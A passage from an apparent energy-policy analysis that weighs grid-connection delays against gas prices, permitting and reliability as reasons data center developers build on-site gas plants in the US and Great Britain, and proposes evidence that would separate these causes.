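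The effects of site size and grid delay are hard to separate. British data center projects in the queue average about 200 MW, less than a sixth of the average US gas plant in BloombergNEF's August count. Larger connection requests usually need more network upgrades and so take longer. But a developer may also choose a huge site because it already plans to generate its own power and isn't limited by the local grid's capacity.

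In BloombergNEF's base case, data centers would need 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 if grid connections never sped up, which is 29% of what developers have announced in the US. The other 117 GW would be surplus unless demand for data centers is much higher, which is possible. The chip scenario has 63 GW more US data centers by 2033 than the base case. If the grid couldn't supply any of that additional demand, the need for on-site gas would rise to roughly 110 GW.

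The evidence suggests that grid delay and the value of starting sooner led data center developers to look for other sources of power. Access to gas and quick permits made on-site gas plants the usual choice in the US but not in Europe. Delay explains far less of the 165 GW than the headlines imply, because much of that capacity would not be needed even if grid connections remained slow.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

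The most direct evidence of why a developer chose on-site power would be its correspondence with its utility. If the developer asked for a connection, received a late date and then ordered generators, as Vantage did in Virginia, delay is a convincing reason. If it never applied, or turned down an early date, something else mattered more to the decision. Most developers keep this correspondence private, but regulators could require it as part of a permit application.

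How Texas developers respond to the results of Batch Zero, which ERCOT is due to publish in April 2027, will help show whether grid delay is the main reason they build gas plants. The results will give different years for grid power to developers who face similar gas prices and permit rules. If those with early dates cancel their gas plants and those with late dates keep them, delay is probably the main cause. If both groups keep building, cheap gas or a wish for independence from the grid is a better explanation. ERCOT's rules could make the result harder to interpret, because a site with its own generation can start more of its computers under a low limit on grid withdrawals.

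Ohio is also a poor test of how far grid delay leads developers to build their own plants. AEP Ohio's long freeze on new agreements encourages them to do so, but so do its tariff, the state's quick approval of on-site plants and plentiful shale gas. We therefore can't tell from the growth in on-site power there which factor mattered most.

Cleanview's new tracker records the status of each generating unit, including canceled ones. In a few years, researchers should be able to use this data to calculate a completion rate for on-site gas, instead of relying on the rate for grid projects, and to help measure how much of the announced capacity was speculative.

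In Great Britain, Ofgem could test whether grid delay explains the 117 gas cases by matching them with the dates on which the same sites expect grid electricity. It and the network companies already hold this information. If developers are using gas to avoid the wait, most of the cases should come from sites with late dates or none. If Howard Forster of Cadent is right that data centers want two sources of energy for reliability, sites with early dates should be applying for gas about as often as the others.
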